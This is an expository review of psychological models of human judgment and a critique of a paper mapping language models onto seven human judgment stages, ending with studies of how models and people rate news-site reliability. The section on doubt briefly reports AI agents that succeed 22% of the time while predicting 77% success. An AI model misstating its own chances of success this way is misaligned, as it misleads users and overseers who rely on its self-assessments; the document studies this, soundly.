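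Appraisal theories explain Carla's alarm. Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus argued that people feel an emotion when they evaluate what an event means for their goals, so a headline that worries Carla may leave a tea drinker unmoved. The particular emotion also affects judgment. In a 2001 study, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made more pessimistic estimates of risk than angry people did, though both emotions are unpleasant. They proposed that this happens because fear involves a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger involves a sense of certainty and control.

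Carla's hope that the headline is false can also affect how she reasons. In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories and choose their standards of evidence in ways that favour it. She thought this had a limit, because people still need a justification that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer. In one of her experiments, students read an article about a health risk of caffeine for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Among men, who were not at risk according to the article, consumption made no such difference. This makes it less likely that the women who consumed a lot doubted the article simply because they knew more about caffeine.

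### Combining the evidence

Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people combine information, proposed that they often take a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i}$$

$R$ is the judgment. Each piece of evidence has a value $s_i$, which is the answer it supports, and a weight $w_i$, which is how much it counts. The starting impression has a value $s_0$ and a weight $w_0$, which is how strongly it resists new information.

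Suppose Carla rates the headline's chance of being true from 0 to 100. She starts at 50 with a weight of 1. The study gets a value of 80 and a weight of 2, which raises her rating to $(50 + 160)/3 = 70$. Her memory of the withdrawn story gets a value of 20 and a weight of 1, which lowers it to $(50 + 160 + 20)/4 = 57.5$.

Under an averaging rule, unlike an adding rule, evidence that mildly supports a claim can lower a person's confidence in it. If Carla has forgotten about the withdrawn story, she is still at 70 when she finds a second report that mildly supports the headline, with a value of 60 and a weight of 2. Adding up the support would make her more confident, but averaging lowers her rating to $(50 + 160 + 120)/5 = 66$.

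The rule also distinguishes what a source reports from how far people trust it. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) give the example of Egypt and Israel reporting different numbers of aircraft lost in a battle. Someone who averages the reports will end up closer to the figure from the more credible side. The rule predicts that a source has less influence when the other sources are more numerous or more credible, and Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) describe evidence for this from several kinds of judgment. In Carla's case, the study's share of the total weight falls from two-thirds to half when she remembers the withdrawn story.

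The simplest form of the rule, in which the weights are constant, isn't quite right. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked 104 students in late 2020 how likely they would be to take various hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, given some or all of their price, risks and effectiveness. Better effectiveness raised the ratings less when the risk was high. With constant weights, the increase would have been the same whether the risk was high or low. The rule fitted much of the data well when it was changed to move weight from a vaccine's best feature to its worst. Effectiveness then had a weight of 0.59 when it was the worst of the three features and 0.17 when it was the best.

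Even a perfect fit would show only weak equivalence, because Carla could also reach 57.5 by adjusting her opinion a little after each piece of evidence.

### Two judges who share no cues

Psychologists can also study a series of judgments and ask which information a person relied on. Egon Brunswik's lens model, which he developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, is a framework for doing this. Carla can't directly observe whether a headline is true, so she has to infer it from cues, such as the site's reputation and the quality of the writing. One side of the lens represents how the cues relate to the truth, and the other represents how they relate to Carla's judgments.

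*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application of the model by Kenneth Hammond. In 1955 he reported on ten clinical psychologists who estimated the IQs of 78 patients from the patients' responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' IQ test scores was 0.47.

To analyse such a correlation, researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the person's judgments. The lens model equation then divides the correlation $r_a$ between judgments and truth into parts:

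$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1 - R_e^2)(1 - R_s^2)}$$

$R_e$ is how well the first formula predicts the truth, and $R_s$ is how well the second predicts the judgments. A low $R_s$ usually means the person uses the cues inconsistently. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. $C$ is the correlation between their errors, and it can reflect cues that the researchers left out or that the person used in a nonlinear way. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, $r_a$ was 0.55, $G$ was 0.81, $R_e$ was 0.79, $R_s$ was 0.80 and $C$ was 0.05.

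The equation can also compare two judges if we put the second judge's verdicts in place of the truth. Hammond and two colleagues studied pairs of people in this way in the 1960s. Suppose Carla and her friend Dev rate the same hundred headlines. Carla considers only the site's reputation, while Dev considers only the quality of the writing. Reputable sites tend to publish better writing, so across these headlines the two cues correlate at 0.9. If both judges apply their cue with perfect consistency, $R_1 = R_2 = 1$ and the second term disappears. Carla's formula is just the reputation score and Dev's is just the writing score, so $G$ is the correlation between the cues:

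$$r_{12} = 0.9 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.9$$

Their verdicts correlate at 0.9 although they have no cue in common. Nothing in the calculation requires Dev to be human.

Real judges are less consistent. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are both 0.8 and $C$ is zero, the correlation between Carla and Dev drops to $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$. Two equally inconsistent judges who both relied on reputation would correlate at $1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. With a hundred headlines, the difference between 0.58 and 0.64 would be hard to tell from chance.

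A better test is to choose headlines whose cues conflict, such as well-written stories from disreputable sites. If reputation and writing quality were completely uncorrelated in the new set, Carla's and Dev's verdicts would be uncorrelated too, whereas two judges who both used reputation would still agree. Brunswik was concerned about this approach because he wanted experiments to represent the situations that people actually face. Someone who sees many unnatural combinations of cues may start to judge differently.

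### Checking the answer and setting the standard

Carla also has to decide whether her estimate is good enough. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into two levels. At the object level a person reads, remembers and reasons. The meta-level contains a model of this activity. In *monitoring*, information passes up to the meta-level and updates that model. In *control*, information passes down and starts, changes or stops an activity at the object level.

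Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, explains the distinction with a student preparing for an exam. Noticing that she can't remember a chapter is monitoring, and deciding to reread it is control. The process can go badly wrong. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but later recalled only 49%. For Carla, monitoring is noticing that 57.5 is not a confident answer, and control is searching for another report or putting off the decision.

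How confident she needs to be depends on what she values. Let $c_F$ be the cost of acting on a false headline and $c_M$ the cost of ignoring a true one. Carla minimises her expected cost by acting if the probability that the headline is true exceeds

$$\frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

Cutting down on coffee for a week is a small sacrifice, while ignoring a real risk to her heart could be serious. If she rates these harms 1 and 4, she should cut down at any probability above 0.2. When deciding whether to warn a friend, she may worry more about spreading a false alarm. If she rates the harm of a false alarm 4 and the harm of failing to warn 1, she should wait until the probability exceeds 0.8. At 0.575, she drinks less coffee but doesn't share the story.

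There is some evidence that people and animals can change their standard for giving an answer without changing how well they perceive. Signal-detection theory separately measures how well someone can tell two kinds of stimulus apart and how readily they give a particular answer. According to Sternberg, rewards and penalties affect this readiness but not the ability to tell the stimuli apart. It was harder to show that the ability can change without the readiness, because the usual measures of readiness also changed when the stimuli became more difficult to distinguish. Experiments with pigeons eventually separated the two approximately by controlling the rewards differently.

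### Do the stages happen in order?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call their seven stages "sequential", but their descriptions don't fit a strict sequence. They say that the operations involved in perceiving a situation occur simultaneously, in "mutually constraining loops", and that expectations and social knowledge affect what people notice. They describe emotion and goals as shaping judgment continuously. They also say that values and an awareness of one's own limits guide reasoning, although they assign these to later stages.

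Experiments also show that one process can begin before another has finished. In a 1992 study that Sternberg describes, Allen Osman and colleagues showed people a letter or a digit on the left or right of a screen. The side indicated which hand to use, and the type of character indicated whether to respond. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed the brain starting to prepare one hand after about 170 ms. When the letters and digits looked more alike, people took 43 ms longer to stop preparing a response they were not supposed to make, but they started preparing it no later. So they began to prepare a hand before they had worked out whether to respond.

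In 1979 James McClelland proposed a *cascade* model in which each process continuously passes partial results to the next. Under some conditions this model produces delays that add up almost exactly as they would with separate stages. Additive delays therefore don't prove that one stage ends before the next begins. They are still evidence of separate functions, because even the cascade model produces this pattern only when each factor affects a different process. Some simple tasks may involve a strict sequence. Seth Roberts and Sternberg examined the full distribution of response times in five sets of data and found that, of the models they compared, only a version of the stage model fitted.

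Information can also flow backwards. In 1969 Gerald Reicher found that people identify a briefly flashed letter better when it is part of a word than when it appears alone. McClelland and David Rumelhart later explained this with a model in which knowledge of words influences letter perception while it is still under way. Sternberg argues that feedback doesn't necessarily rule out stages. A reader might form a first guess about a blurred word and then examine the word again with that guess in mind. One attempt would follow the other, even if the same part of the brain carried out both.

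Emotion is especially hard to confine to one stage. Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues reported in 2006 that people could detect fainter patterns just after seeing a fearful face. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that many supposed effects of emotions and desires on perception are instead effects on attention, memory or the answers people give. Even if they are right, emotion affects more than one part of judgment. Carla's alarm might draw her eye to the word "risk", remind her of a relative's heart attack and make her demand better evidence.

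Metacognition also overlaps with the other stages. People can often judge whether they know an answer faster than they can recall it, which is how a quiz contestant can press the buzzer before recalling the answer. Nelson and Narens therefore place monitoring throughout learning and remembering. Carla might feel unsure as soon as she sees the site's name, and that feeling could determine how carefully she reads the rest.

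Most of the scheme still holds if we treat the stages as functions instead of steps in time. We can still ask whether someone monitors their confidence, what impairs that monitoring, and whether it can change while the other functions stay the same. The sleep experiment separated two functions in a task that took about half a second, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues assemble their seven stages from separate lines of research and report no experiment that separates all of them within a single judgment.

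Arguments that depend on the order of the stages fail. For instance, a difference in an early stage need not carry through to every later one, because later processes may correct it. A comparison also has to consider how the functions interact. If one reader checks their confidence while reading and another does so only after reaching a verdict, they don't share a process at that level of description.

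## How language models are mapped onto the stages of human judgment

Quattrociocchi and colleagues pair each of their seven human stages with something that happens when a language model answers a question. They hold that people and models differ in kind at every stage, and they call each difference a fault line. Suppose Carla pastes the coffee headline into a chatbot and asks whether it is true, instead of thinking about it herself.

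| Human stage | Machine counterpart | With the coffee headline | Fault line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory and social information | Textual prompt | The chatbot receives Carla's question and the headline | Grounding |
| Perceptual and situational parsing | Tokenization and preprocessing | Software cuts the text into tokens | Parsing |
| Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Pattern recognition in embeddings | "Coffee" gets a list of numbers similar to that of "tea" | Experience |
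| Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference via neural layers | The layers transform the lists | Motivation |
| Reasoning and information integration | Textual context integration | Attention relates "risk" to "study finds" | Causality |
| Metacognitive calibration and error-monitoring | Forced confidence and hallucination | The chatbot gives a verdict, with or without good grounds | Metacognitive |
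| Value-sensitive judgment | Probabilistic prediction | The software picks a likely next token | Value |

The human column lists what each part of judgment is for, while the machine column mostly lists operations that software carries out, so some of the difference between them comes from how the table describes each side. If we described Carla in the same terms as the chatbot, her reasoning would consist of nerve cells exchanging chemical signals, and nothing in that description looks like weighing a study against a site's record. A table that listed "reasoning" for the model and "chemical signalling" for Carla would show a fault line in the opposite direction.

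Defenders of the scheme would need tests or inspection of the network to show that the machine column lists operations because the model has no functions to list. That may be true, but it is the conclusion of the argument, so it cannot also be a premise.

The machine column doesn't contain seven separate steps either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the fourth stage as layers that combine information using attention, and the fifth as attention combining information, but these are the same layers. "Forced confidence and hallucination" is a kind of bad result, not an operation. A model that generates text has about three steps: software cuts the input into tokens, the network computes probabilities, and software picks a token. Almost everything in dispute happens in the second step.

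### A walk from token to token

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base much of their case on a description of text generation as a random walk. In a simple random walk, a walker moves between the points of a network by chance, and each link has a fixed probability. Here the points are the tokens in the vocabulary. If $c_t = (w_1, \dots, w_t)$ is the text so far, the software draws the next token from

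$$w_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

then adds it to the text and draws again. The answer is the path that these draws trace.

They conclude that a model never arrives at a belief, because its "conclusion" is only the place where the path stops. In their view, the model samples true and false sentences in the same way, so a *hallucination*, a fluent statement with no basis in fact, is normal operation and not a malfunction. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but the authors hold that size adds nothing directed at truth.

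They are right about the draw itself. Its best-known setting is the temperature $T$, which changes the probabilities to

$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "unreliable" has a probability of 0.6 and "reliable" has 0.2. Then "unreliable" is three times as likely as "reliable" at a temperature of 1, nine times as likely at 0.5, and about 1.7 times as likely at 2. No temperature makes "reliable" the likelier word, even if the site is in fact reliable. Anything that favours true answers has to be in $P$ already.

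The random-walk description doesn't specify how the network computes $P$. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that the probabilities depend on the whole text so far and on many layers of processing, not on fixed links between words. With fixed links, "is" would have the same likely successors in "the capital of France is" and "seven times eight is". The random walk can still describe the model if each point is a whole text. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ texts of 20 tokens, so the network has to work out probabilities for texts that nobody has written. It might do this with crude word associations or with a detailed model of coffee, hearts and medical journals, and the software would draw the next token the same way in either case.

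An older formalism shows how little follows from a description of this kind. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, compare language models with production systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one string of symbols with another. One of their examples divides by five. The input is a row of strokes, and at each step the system applies the first of these rules that fits:

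1. Replace `*|||||` with `|*`.
2. If there is a `*`, stop.
3. Put a `*` at the front.

Eleven strokes contain no star, so rule 3 adds one. Rule 1 then applies twice, each time removing five strokes from the right of the star and adding one to the left. The result is `||*|`, or 2 remainder 1. Ordered rules like these can carry out any computation a computer can. We therefore can't tell whether a system is dividing, reasoning or producing nonsense from the fact that it only extends or rewrites strings.

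The random-walk description also fits Carla. When she texts her friend about coffee, each word has some probability given the words before it, just as in the chatbot's answer, even though she believes what she writes.

### Grounding, parsing and experience

The grounding fault is that people start from sights, sounds and social contact, while a model starts from text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues imagine a model that reads a transcript and takes the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, because it cannot hear the speaker's voice or see their face. They accept that newer models recognise sarcasm and tone better, but say these models usually remain below human level. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi compares a chatbot to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body.

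The example gives the doctor and the chatbot different evidence, since a person reading the transcript couldn't hear the voice either. Many models now also accept images and sound, but the authors answer that these models receive ready-made numerical summaries and do not explore the world with a body. That is a difference between the chatbot and an ordinary doctor, but it probably matters less for the coffee headline. Carla also read the headline on a screen, although she understands it partly because she has a heart and drinks coffee.

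The parsing fault is that people take in a situation as a meaningful whole, with its objects, intentions and threats, whereas tokenization splits text without regard to meaning. The authors give the example of a tokenizer that splits "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". They also mention tokenizers that mishandle prefixes such as the "un-" in "unsafe", which could lead a model to miss a negation.

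But tokenization is only the first step in parsing. A closer counterpart in Carla is her eyes registering edges and strokes, which doesn't detect intentions either. The network's layers can put the pieces of a word back together and use the words around it, so anything like human parsing would have to happen there. The early steps still differ in ways that can affect the answers. A model usually receives larger chunks than the individual letters Carla sees, which helps explain why some models have miscounted the letters in short words.

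The experience fault is a difference in what people and models draw on when they interpret text. People use remembered events, early intuitions about objects and minds, and learned concepts. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a model has only statistical associations, with no record of what happened to it and when. They say that, as a result, some models accept physically impossible events as plausible, and some lose track of people's beliefs in situations that young children understand.

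The lack of event memory doesn't by itself rule out human judgment. K.C. had lost his memory of events but could still play chess and use facts he had learned. Unlike a model, though, he had lived through the events he couldn't recall. The test failures are evidence about the models that researchers tested, and later models may not share them. Even a model that passed every such test would not have had a childhood, so passing wouldn't show that it got its concepts of objects and minds the way children do.

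### Motivation and causes

Carla's alarm and her hope that the headline is false push her towards some thoughts and away from others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues match this stage with the model's layers, which they say compute without wanting anything. Training on human ratings makes a model behave as if it had preferences, but they say this creates no desires or commitments. They cite a study in which a model rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose. Someone who cared about the woman's welfare probably wouldn't answer that way.

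The answers are good evidence that the model did not apply a consistent concern for welfare, but weaker evidence that it had no goals at all, because people's moral answers can also conflict. Knowing that a tendency has an external origin is also not enough to know what it has become. The authors trace many human motives to evolution, which has no motives of its own. Finding out whether some state inside a model does for it what alarm does for Carla would require measurements of the network.

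The causality fault is that people reason with models of cause and effect, while language models rely on correlations in text. Carla might ask whether the coffee drinkers in the study also smoked more, and whether their hearts would have been healthier if they had given up coffee. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a language model can reproduce the wording of such questions without building the causal model behind them. Their main evidence is that language models did substantially worse when researchers asked about unseen or hypothetical causal relationships.

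This drop suggests that the models' earlier success depended partly on familiar material. The models may still have had some causal knowledge, just as a student who struggles with an unfamiliar problem may still know some physics. Training text also describes many experiments and their results, and a network could learn something about causes by predicting those results, even though it never ran an experiment itself. Neither the paper's evidence nor its random-walk account rules this out.

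### A proof that nobody had written

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further, writing that a model's integration of text "lacks any genuine reasoning". Recent AI-generated mathematics makes this claim hard to defend. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof-checking software Lean.

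The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour, and the colour at one end of a link determines the colour required at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, we can find it easily by trying each colour at one starting point and following the links. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few links conflict. He proposed that, with enough colours, it is as hard to tell a network in which nearly all the links can be satisfied from one in which hardly any can as it is to solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

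According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The AI could not have copied a proof that nobody had written, and software can check that each step follows from earlier ones. A critic could still refuse to call this reasoning, but then "reasoning" would seem to mean human-style reasoning, which would make the fault line true by definition.

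The proof doesn't show that the AI reasons as mathematicians do. There was no human proof to compare it with, so it lacks even the limited evidence that matching outputs would provide. A finished proof also leaves out most of the search that led to it. A machine might need an enormous number of failed attempts to find a construction that a mathematician would find after a few promising ideas.

A result from May 2026 suggests how the searches might differ. An OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" but applied known tools extremely well. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that people's belief in the conjecture probably limited their progress.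 If so, mathematicians had suitable tools but spent too little time looking for a counterexample.

Neither result is directly relevant to the causality fault. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but Carla wants to know what coffee does to people's hearts.

### Doubt and stakes

The metacognitive fault is the most specific of the seven. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". Carla can notice that she doesn't know enough and decline to judge, but a model must always produce another token. They regard a printed "I'm not sure" as more text, not as a sign of internal monitoring, and they consider hallucinations unavoidable.

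This argument is mistaken because producing a token is different from giving an answer. A model that prints "I don't know" produces tokens without answering the question. The important questions are whether it prints those words more often when it would otherwise be wrong, and whether something inside it that tracks its accuracy causes it to do so.

There is some evidence of such tracking. In a test reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a model had to work out which piece its partner meant. The model carried information about whether its choice was correct, although its raw token probabilities were far too high, averaging 0.97. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some AI agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Their confidence was badly *calibrated*,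 meaning it did not match how often they succeeded. People can be badly calibrated too, like the volunteers who recalled only about half of what they were sure they had learned.

On this view, the metacognitive fault is a difference of degree. People and models can both compare an uncertain estimate with a threshold and then answer, look for more evidence or decline. People learn how confident to be partly from the consequences of their mistakes, while models learn it from patterns in their training. If a model is told to answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.8 and it sometimes declines, it has suspended judgment in its outward behaviour. This refutes the claim that a model must always answer, but it doesn't establish that the model and a person use the same process, because a thermostat also compares a reading with a threshold.

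Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, but the result is narrower than their conclusion. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that a model cannot infer from anything else it has learned. If the model's probabilities are calibrated in a certain statistical sense, it will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. The result gives no reason to expect hallucinations about arithmetic or facts that appear often. Kalai and Vempala also suggest that training after the prediction stage can reduce these hallucinations.

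The value fault is about what a judgment commits someone to. If Carla warns her friend about coffee, she acts on what she cares about and may be embarrassed if the story is false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model only predicts likely words, that its errors have no consequences for it, and that it can support a verdict only by generating more text.

Carla clearly has more at stake than the chatbot, but we would still call a rating a judgment if it came from a volunteer who rates news sites for a fixed fee and has little to lose from a wrong answer. Carla could also tell the chatbot that a false alarm would be four times as bad as a missed warning, and it could apply her threshold of 0.8. The chatbot would then be calculating with her values, much as an accountant can follow a client's priorities without sharing them. The two would still reach a decision differently, because Carla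 has to work out for herself the values that the chatbot receives as an instruction.

### Whole people and bare models

Cabitza and Colombo also worry that people may mistake fluent text for knowledge, but they object to the comparison behind this worry. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a language model that lacks its instructions, search tools and users. In their view, the imbalance is to a considerable extent "established by its premises".

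They also think the mapping idealises human judgment. People often infer causes from correlations, misjudge their own confidence and give opinions when they should wait. Scientists catch many such errors through written records, replication and review, so it is unfair to credit the individual mind with what the whole system achieves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do call human judgment biased and imperfect, but they say that other people and institutions help to correct it, and their table includes no comparable help for models.

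Elsewhere in the paper, they discuss retrieval, tools and external memory, which they call "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions". They argue that such additions can reduce errors but don't create belief, understanding or accountability, and could even make matters worse by making the answers more persuasive.

The reply is most convincing against a system that adds a few search results to its prompt but ignores their content. It is less convincing when a chatbot opens the coffee study, finds that the headline exaggerates the risk, and changes its verdict. That chatbot has carried out a check, whether or not it has beliefs. If no added function can count until the system also has beliefs, the disagreement is no longer about the individual stages. It would be fairer to compare Carla working from memory with a model that has no tools, and Carla using her phone with a model that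 can search the web.

Cabitza and Colombo would go further and study the entire practice of prompting a model, interpreting its text and checking it. They compare a model to a telescope, which doesn't perceive as an astronomer does but can still help to produce knowledge. Celi (2026) similarly argues in *Understanding Is Not in the Text* that understanding lies in people's responsibility for meaning, not in fluent text. Studying the entire practice can show whether a newsroom that uses AI is reliable, but not whether the AI and the journalists go through the same steps, because a reliable newsroom can divide its work among very different procedures.

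### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word *epistemia* for the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. A search engine gives Carla a list of pages to compare, but a chatbot gives her one finished answer. She may then feel she knows whether coffee is dangerous without having examined any evidence. The researchers say this can happen even when the answer is correct, and they distinguish epistemia from trusting a machine too much.

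The definition of epistemia has shifted between publications. In their 2025 paper, it is a product of the models' architecture, while in *Scientific American*, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. Bini and Quattrociocchi (2026), in *Epistemia in the classroom*, apply the idea to how people decide that someone understands a subject, which becomes a problem for teachers when polished essays are easy to generate. The definition based on architecture depends on the fault lines because it assumes that models cannot evaluate evidence. The definition based on readers does not depend on them, since Carla could accept a smooth answer without checking it even if the chatbot reasoned exactly as she does.

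Some experimental evidence supports the version about readers. In a mock-trial study that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, jurors judged more confident witnesses to be more credible and more expert. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people without access to AI suspended judgment about 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another, while people who could ask an AI almost never suspended judgment. Access to advice also nearly doubled people's reported confidence. Offering money for accuracy did not significantly increase their willingness to suspend judgment. These results describe how the advice affects its readers, and a confident human adviser could have the same effect.

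### Other ways to draw the map

Sumers and colleagues map language models onto human cognition for a different purpose, to design better AI agents. They start from cognitive architectures, which are programs whose structure is based on human thought. One of these, Soar, keeps current perceptions and goals in a working memory and has separate long-term memories for facts, past experiences and rules of action. In each cycle, it uses its rules to propose and rank possible actions, then carries out the best one.

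CoALA, a framework by Sumers and colleagues, arranges the software around a language model in a similar way. An agent that checks headlines could hold the coffee story in working memory, retrieve a record of the site's withdrawn story, and choose between opening the study and giving a verdict. They use much the same mathematics as the random-walk account, treating the model as a system that assigns a probability $P(Y \mid X)$ to each continuation $Y$ of a text $X$, but they ask what such a system could do with memory and a procedure for making decisions.

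CoALA maps processes, because it specifies how information passes between an agent's parts. An engineer can therefore deliberately give an agent a version of a human process, such as looking up past events before deciding. But CoALA does not explain how the language model inside the agent works, and a part with a human name may work differently from its human counterpart. In people, for example, memories of facts and memories of experiences can fade separately. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that CoALA distinguishes the two but does not give them different rules for updating or forgetting.

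In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead map models onto human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their scale is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and analysing which scores tend to rise and fall together. It covers ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since surpassed both.

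Hendrycks and colleagues use narrow tests partly so that a system can't make up for a missing ability with a different one. This makes their scores more informative than the score on a single broad exam, but they still measure only whether a system succeeds, not how. The human theory also describes differences between people. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on another, the tests may draw on something that human minds share, but a model could pass them using unrelated parts of its network.

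In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that could not retain anything new would lose only ten points. Reynolds notes that many models make up for this weakness with very long inputs or by retrieving stored documents. Such a model might match a person's answers about last week's meeting by rereading the whole transcript, whereas the person would answer from memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same human theory but gives separate ratings for the range of tasks a system can do and for how well its performance matches people's. Memory and speed count toward the second rating.

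*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Citing Marr, Burnell and colleagues are the most explicit about what their list leaves out, saying that it covers what a system can accomplish and not how it does so. A model could therefore score well on metacognition by any method that let it monitor and control its own work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept that score and still deny that the model has metacognition in their sense.

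Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting what percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. Good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create more.

They would test a complete system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that the software around a model may then make it seem more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools complicate a comparison of processes even more, because Ana gets $10.05 with either a pencil or a calculator but carries the 2 only when she uses the pencil.

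## Experiments that compare how people and models reach their answers

To learn how a person or model reached a judgment, researchers have to record more than the judgment itself. Some ask for reasons or a ranking of criteria. Some estimate from many judgments how much each piece of information counted. Others use *process measures*, which record features of how a person or model does a task, such as the order of choices or the reaction to an error, rather than the final score.

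### Rating 2,286 news sites

Loru and colleagues gave six models the text of news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable" or giving examples. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. The researchers compared the models' labels with those of NewsGuard, whose experts rate sites on editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy.

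NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the 2,286 sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini mislabeled 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right. The researchers think this probably comes from training text in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together.

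A second rating organization, Media Bias/Fact Check, has a middle category. The models often matched more than 90% of its high and low ratings, but they disagreed with one another about the sites in this category. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three-quarters of them unreliable, while Gemini divided them more evenly.

The models also had to give keywords explaining each label. For reliable sites they often gave terms such as "local news", and for unreliable sites terms such as "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of politicians. Keywords that only summarized a site's content were similar for both groups, which suggests that the labels had more to do with how a site presented its topics than with the topics themselves. Loru and colleagues treat the keywords as indirect evidence of how the models chose the labels. But the keywords are also outputs, and a model that prints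 "deep state" beside the label "unreliable" may have reached that label in another way.

A further test is more informative. The researchers gave the models only a site's web address and measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is how often a label is right when the model uses it. Recall, $R$, is the share of sites deserving the label that receive it. Gemini's F1 was 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone, while GPT-4o mini's was 0.79 and 0.77. A fairly high F1 doesn't require much knowledge, since a program that called all 2,286 sites reliable would have a precision of 0.52, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.68 for that label. Even so, both models did nearly as well without the homepage.

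Despite that result, a model may still use the page when it has one, and Gemini clearly gained something from the text. People can also judge by reputation, and a regular newspaper reader could rate many outlets from their names alone. To separate the effects of name and text, researchers could put a trusted outlet's name on a disreputable outlet's text and see which one the verdicts of models and people follow.

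### Fifty people and a chain of agents

Loru and colleagues then put people and a model through the same procedure. They recruited 50 adults in Rome with no training in checking sources. Each participant received six possible criteria for judging a news site, chose five and ranked them. Participants visited six Italian-language sites, read up to two articles on each, scored every site from 1 to 5 on the chosen criteria, and said whether it was reliable.

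The researchers built a chain of agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate websites. The first agent chose and ranked five criteria. Two more downloaded a site's homepage and up to two articles. Five others each scored the site on one criterion without access to the other scores, and a final agent turned their assessments into a verdict. Some sites blocked automatic downloads, so the agents could rate only 27 of the 37 sites that people had rated.

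The participants' verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they also rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of the sites that the participants trusted. Their perfect record on unreliable sites is weak evidence of discernment, because anyone who rejects most sites will catch most of the unreliable ones.

The agents and the human participants both usually ranked factual accuracy first, but they differed on the other criteria. The agents consistently placed ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it) among the top three. The participants rarely chose it and often ranked it last when they did. They cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

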